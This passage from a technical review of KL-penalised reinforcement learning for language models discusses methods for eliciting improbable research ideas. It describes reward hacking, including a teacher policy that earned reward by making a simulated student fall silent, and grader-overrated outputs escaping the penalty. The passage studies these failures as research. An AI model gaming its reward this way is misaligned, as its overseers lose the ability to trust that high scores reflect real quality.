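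Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. But independence seems to fail in practice, and they think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any error. Selecting for extremely high scores then yields mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

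They do not claim that training must end in catastrophe. The harmful policies are one of many families of high-scoring policies, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They consider failure more likely when developers fix the total divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β, than when both reward and divergence can keep growing.

### When the reference model faces something new

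The penalty can also fail because the reference model only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. If people never do something but the imitator does it 1% of the time, the policy can also do it 1% of the time without penalty.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. The proof has four steps:

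1. Take any explanation of how people behave, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Build a second explanation that agrees with it until the event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. All past data fit both explanations equally well. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, the imitator must still give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. After the event, a policy can follow the reward-seeking behaviour at a total cost of at most Δ bits of divergence.

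Δ is small when the reward and the event are simple to describe, and the bound does not depend directly on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple new events rarer, and does so extremely slowly. A limit on total divergence must therefore be quite tight to prevent reward-seeking behaviour, even behaviour that no human would ever show.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted silence. A judge preferred the original model's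 conversations 88.7% of the time, and 84.7% of the time when the budget was 10 nats.

The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real language model is, and a policy capable enough to find a strategy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The experiment did not test whether such strategies are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The danger is greater for an agent that acts over a long period than for a policy that writes one proposal and receives one score.

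Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it, and triggers a request for help when the explanations disagree. In theory, a system that stays close to this model is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people the model imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build the model efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues admit that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

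Research is a difficult case for any reference model because it deliberately seeks new situations. The teacher experiment also suggests that a KL budget may restrict the wrong things. Twenty nats were enough for a policy to abandon conversation, while guiding Fable 5.1 to the median paper's idea took 48.5. The models and measurement methods differ, so these numbers are not directly comparable. But a simple bad habit can use little of the budget because one early departure from the reference model makes the rest predictable, whereas a good new idea may need several specific and improbable choices.

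## How can training reach unlikely ideas without giving up the protection?

Developers can obtain unlikely ideas more often by changing the reward, the reference model, the prompt or the divergence, or by searching the outputs of an unchanged model. Most of these methods weaken the KL penalty's protection, though for different outputs. Researchers have tried search and prompting on research ideas, but nearly all the evidence on changes to training comes from mathematics, code, molecules or ordinary chat.

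### Raising the reward of good but improbable ideas

Under the ordinary penalty, two ideas with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference model. Setting the log-odds formula to zero gives the condition for two outputs a and b to be equally likely under the target distribution:

r(b) − r(a) = β · [ log Q(a) − log Q(b) ].

For training to favor a rarer output as much as a more common one, the rarer output's reward must be higher by β times its extra surprisal under the reference model. Suppose ideas A and B both deserve a reward of 0.9, and the reference model writes A 1,000 times as often as B. Since ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, B needs an extra reward of 0.691 at β = 0.1, or 0.0069 at β = 0.001.

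GX-Chen and colleagues turned this condition into a training method in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It changes the rewards in each batch of samples as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and count every output with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good outputs, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
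3. Give every good output y the reward r(z) + β · [ log Q(z) − log Q(y) ].
4. Leave all other rewards unchanged, and train as usual.

In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.9, while B's reward rises to 1.591 at β = 0.1. In the target distribution, the new reward cancels each good output's own reference probability, so every good output has the same weight, Q(z) · exp(r(z)/β). A and B are therefore equally likely at any positive β.

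MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold. With τ at 0.8, an idea that scores 0.81 becomes as likely as one that scores 0.99. This loses information if the scores are accurate, but most of the evaluators Xin and colleagues tested struggled to rank the better research ideas.

The method removes protection from the outputs that score well. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with reverse KL, training behaves as if every good output had the anchor's reference probability, which reduces the penalty on those outputs. The full penalty still applies to improbable outputs with low scores, but training would have done little to raise their probability anyway. If the grader overrates a strange proposal enough to put it over the threshold, the penalty no longer keeps training from making that proposal more likely.

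A further problem for research is that MARA equalises the probabilities of texts, not ideas. In an earlier example, idea A had a million equally likely wordings and idea B had ten. If every wording passes the threshold, each gets the same target probability, and A goes from 1,000 times as likely as B to 100,000 times. To avoid this, a developer would have to group samples that express the same idea and use the probability of each idea in the formula, but it is difficult to judge which proposals express the same idea.

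Wording matters less when the answers are very short. When the task was to choose randomly between 1 and 2, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, but many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, using a learned reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table gives results on separate creative prompts, with ten answers to each.

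| Training | Score from a different reward model | Distinct answers out of ten | Average difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored best on quality, and the forward KL version gave noticeably more distinct answers. The reverse KL version's gain was about as large as the margin of error. Neither version's answers varied in meaning as much as the model's answers did before training.

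The gains on molecules were small. The reward combined a molecule's predicted binding to a protein, its likeness to known drugs, and whether a program could find a way to synthesise it. With 10,000 evaluations, adding MARA to REINVENT, a leading method, raised the number of distinct molecules above the stricter threshold from 1,614 to 1,796 on one task and from 1,098 to 1,235 on another. But on the second task, REINVENT alone found 1,488 with a different setting, more than MARA found with any of the three settings tried. Broader measures of structural variety did not clearly improve. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test MARA on research ideas.

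Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by how often the policy produces that outcome, which changes the target of training. Without a KL penalty, the policy should then produce each outcome in proportion to its reward, so two ideas with rewards of 0.6 and 0.9 would make up 40% and 60% of its output. Adding the penalty pulls this mixture towards the reference model, and β sets how far.

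### Paying a bonus for novelty

A novelty bonus rewards an output for differing from other outputs, whatever its reference probability. Adding a fixed bonus to the reward multiplies the output's target weight by exp(bonus/β). At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.691 for B would make it as likely as A, as MARA does. But nothing ensures that a novelty score will be exactly the right size, so the bonus may be too small to matter or large enough to outweigh quality.

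*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested such a bonus on mathematics. For each problem, the training program stores numerical summaries of the meaning of the six most recent correct answers. The bonus for a new answer is one minus its highest similarity to any of these or to any other answer in its group. Only correct answers can earn the bonus, so it does not reward unusual mistakes. The program multiplies the bonus by a coefficient γ and adds it after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, since adding it earlier would distort the reward for correctness.

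The size of the bonus strongly affected accuracy. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| γ | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on at least one of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The policy solved more problems, and a wider range of them, at γ = 1, but at γ = 5 it did worse than with no bonus, even though wrong answers received none.

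Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding answers to which the policy assigned low probability, which is roughly the opposite of a KL penalty. This gave 49.4% on a single attempt and 67.9% over 16, well below the results with the bonus for differences in meaning. Improbability was a poorer guide to useful variety than comparing the answers directly. None of these runs used a KL penalty (β = 0), so they do not show how a bonus and a penalty would work together.

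Research lacks the reliable check for correctness that made this bonus safe. A judge would have to decide which ideas qualify, and the policy could then earn the bonus with unusual ideas that the judge overrates. The bonus also compares an answer only with the policy's own recent answers, so an idea already well known in the field could still earn it. The closest test on research ideas is the brief trial in which Si and colleagues penalised overlapping words.

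### Moving the reference model

A developer can also keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Suppose that training reaches the target distribution each time. After one round, the policy is proportional to Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies in the same factor again, so after k rounds the policy is proportional to

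Q(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β).

This is the target distribution of a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would therefore end at the same distribution as one run at β = 0.01.

Take the earlier pair of ideas, where A has a probability of 1/10 and a reward of 0.6, B has a probability of 1/10,000 and a reward of 0.9, and everything else earns nothing. At β = 0.1, each round adds 3 nats to B's log-odds relative to A:

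| Round | A | B | KL from the latest reference, in nats | KL from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.019 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.713 | 0.287 | 0.56 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.890 | 0.80 | 8.11 |

The policy has moved 8.11 nats from the original model, but a developer who watched only the divergence from the latest reference would see three modest steps totaling 3.55 nats. With enough rounds, the penalty doesn't limit the total distance, and errors in the reward also build up. If B's reward should have been 0.6, the error of 0.3 gives B 3 nats too many in every round.

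Resets still have an advantage over a single run with a small β. B makes up 2% of the samples by the end of the first round and 29% by the end of the second, so training has far more examples of it to learn from. The pauses between rounds also let developers have experts check the new ideas and retrain the reward model on them. Without such checks, resets end up no safer than the single run.

Resets cannot help an unlikely idea gain on a likelier one that earns the same reward. If A and B both earn 0.9, each round multiplies their weights by the same factor, and A remains 1,000 times as likely as B.

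The best-documented resets come from work on reasoning at NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set β to only 0.0001, but found that the penalty could still dominate the updates later in training. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's memory of earlier updates.

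Simply extending the first run sharply reduced performance on programming problems, and a reset restored progress. Over eight successive runs, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often failed to follow. Liu and colleagues also added data, changed the reward and varied the number of samples between runs, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the resets.

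*ProRL*, discussed earlier, used the same kind of resets. NVIDIA's follow-up, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, reports continued gains over more than 3,000 steps and less overlap between the model's word sequences and its pretraining data. Less overlap means the model copies less wording, but it doesn't establish that the model's ideas are new.

In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) regularly update the reference model during training. The policy stays within a KL limit of a recent version but can move well away from the first one. Their full method reached 52% on a set of competition problems, compared with 47% for a standard model of the same family. The method also corrected how GRPO weights its penalty and limited extreme updates, so this comparison does not isolate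 the effect of the moving reference either. Neither team tested research ideas.

Instead of replacing the reference model, a developer can flatten it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. With a coefficient η for this bonus, GX-Chen and colleagues derive a target distribution proportional to

Q(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) ).

If η equals β, the exponent on Q is one half, and the odds between two equally good ideas shrink from 1,000:1 to about 32:1. This helps the less likely idea without requiring a measure of novelty. But it also raises the relative probability of gibberish, and there is far more possible gibberish than sensible text, so only a small entropy bonus is safe. Liu and colleagues call tuning a fixed entropy coefficient "notoriously brittle".

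### Putting unfamiliar literature in the prompt

The KL penalty compares the policy and the reference model on the same prompt. If a developer adds a paper to the prompt, both models receive it, and the penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference model's probabilities given that paper. The paper's effect on those probabilities adds nothing to the penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives an idea a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the prompt only names a problem, and 1 in 100 when the prompt also contains a paper on a useful method from another field. The idea's surprisal falls by 4.61 nats, so at β = 0.1 it needs 0.46 less reward to offset its low probability. The penalty still discourages the policy from answering the new prompt in ways that are very unlikely under the reference model.

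The difficulty is choosing the paper. If only one paper in 10,000 helps and the program picks papers at random, the idea's average probability rises by 1%. If 100 of the papers help, that probability doubles. A good search tool or a knowledgeable person can do much better, but then supplies part of the idea. Naming one paper out of 10,000 takes up to 13.3 bits, much like the guidance that Wen and colleagues counted in their experiments.

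Jansen and colleagues found that later literature supported a model's novelty-focused laws much more often when they gave the model relevant papers, but their test involved no training. The studies of idea-writing policies described earlier did not train the same policy with and without unfamiliar literature, so the effect of such literature on a trained policy is unknown.

A related method puts part of an answer in the prompt. When every attempt at a problem fails, Hu and colleagues take a promising beginning from one of the failed attempts and have the policy continue from there. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p and a continuation with probability q, the expected number of attempts until a success falls from 1/p to 1/q. Since p is the average of q over all the beginnings the policy might write, at least one beginning is at least as good as a fresh start.

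The method selects beginnings with low average uncertainty about the next token. This measure predicted success better than 20 others, though only moderately. Without the novelty bonus, the method raised accuracy on single attempts by 0.9 points but lowered it over 16 attempts by 1.2, so it narrowed the range of solutions. The same could happen with research proposals, because the beginnings a model is most sure of may well be the most conventional.

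### Replacing the divergence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL is itself a major cause of lost variety. They tested forward KL, which penalises the policy for dropping answers that the reference model gives, and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages how far each model is from an equal mixture of both.

Before training, the starting model answers each problem eight times. If nearly all eight answers are correct, the problem goes into a set where the penalty applies, and the program stores correct answers for the policy to rehearse. All other problems go into a set with no penalty, so the policy is free to explore. The reference model does not have to run during training, which saves computation.

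The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to write database queries. The Bird benchmark matches the training data, while Spider tests the same skill on different data.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
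| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

The alternative divergences helped most on problems from outside the training data. On Bird, forward KL did no better than reverse KL over 16 attempts. Every trained model in the table solved fewer problems over 16 attempts than the untrained model, so the alternative divergences reduced the loss of variety but did not prevent it. When Li and colleagues applied the JS penalty to every problem, accuracy on Bird rose to 76.6% over 16 attempts but fell to 57.4% on one attempt, below the accuracy of GRPO without a penalty.

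The two penalties differed more in how much the model forgot. Before this training, the model averaged 60.4% over multiple attempts at mathematics problems, which the training did not include. Its average fell to 48.5% after training with reverse KL but was 61.0% with forward KL. Some of the gains with forward KL may come from restricting the penalty to problems the model had already mastered, rather than from the type of divergence. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics and database queries, and they acknowledge that their method still depends on what the starting model can do.

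*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) makes the bolder claim that forward KL lets a policy explore high-reward regions to which the starting model assigns low probability. The mathematics supports this when the rare idea has a higher reward, as in the earlier two-idea example.

But GX-Chen and colleagues warn that forward KL may not cover all good answers when used as a penalty on reward training, because the policy does not simply learn to match a varied target. If two ideas earn the same reward, their odds stay at 1,000 to 1 under forward KL too, and a weak penalty still concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs. On the task with two numbers, ordinary training with forward KL also collapsed, and MARA was needed to keep both answers.

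Forward KL also protects less against reward hacking. Suppose 10% of a policy's output is one piece of nonsense that the grader overrates, and the other 90% keeps the reference model's proportions. The forward divergence is about 0.1 nats, whether the reference model would write the nonsense one time in a thousand or one time in a trillion. Reverse KL is about 2.4 nats in the one-in-a-trillion case. A developer who switches to forward KL for research ideas would need a more trustworthy reward.

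### Searching outside training

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged, sample many ideas and keep those that pass a test. This doesn't involve the target distribution or β, but the sampling budget limits how rare the ideas can be. A developer needs about 0.69/p samples for an even chance of seeing an idea with probability p, so doubling the budget reaches ideas half as likely.

Si and colleagues ran at most 800 experiments in each search. That many independent samples would have an even chance of including an idea whose probability is about 1 in 1,150 per sample. With a million samples, the same would be true of an idea with a probability of about 1 in 1.4 million, or 20 bits, but the median recent paper took Fable 5.1 about 70 bits. Sampling alone can therefore find ideas that a model seldom writes, but it has practically no chance of finding a particular 70-bit idea. It may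 still find some other good idea if there are enough of them.

Repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns. In the database experiments by Li and colleagues, every method's results had levelled off by 256 attempts, with GRPO without a penalty solving about 75% of problems. Results level off early when a model has lost variety in training, which is a reason to search with the untrained model or one trained to preserve variety.

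Search limits the damage from very rare grader errors because a text can be chosen only if it is sampled. Choosing from n samples can therefore raise a text's probability by at most a factor of n, however much the grader overrates it. With a million samples, the distribution moves by at most 13.8 nats. Search does little to limit common errors. If the grader overrates one proposal in a thousand, a million samples will contain about a thousand overrated proposals.

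The quality of the filter matters more as good ideas get rarer. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is good, and a judge accepts 80% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. Out of a million proposals, the judge would accept 80 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones, so fewer than 1% of the accepted proposals would be good. Experiments can separate the good proposals from the bad, but testing every accepted proposal would require funding for about 10,000 experiments.

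Feeding results back into the prompt makes better use of a limited budget. Si and colleagues did this with evolutionary search, in one of the few tests that used real research ideas and real experiments. But this approach works only if the intermediate steps also score well.

A developer can then train the model on the ideas that survived. GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods that filter a model's outputs and train it to imitate the best ones can be seen as approximating a high-reward target and moving the policy towards it. The experiments would replace the penalty as the safeguard against bad ideas, since the policy would learn only from ideas that had worked. This is still a suggestion for research proposals. Imitation made policies worse in the studies by Goel and colleagues and Kale and colleagues, but those policies imitated ideas and plans derived from published papers, not a model's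 own successful experiments.
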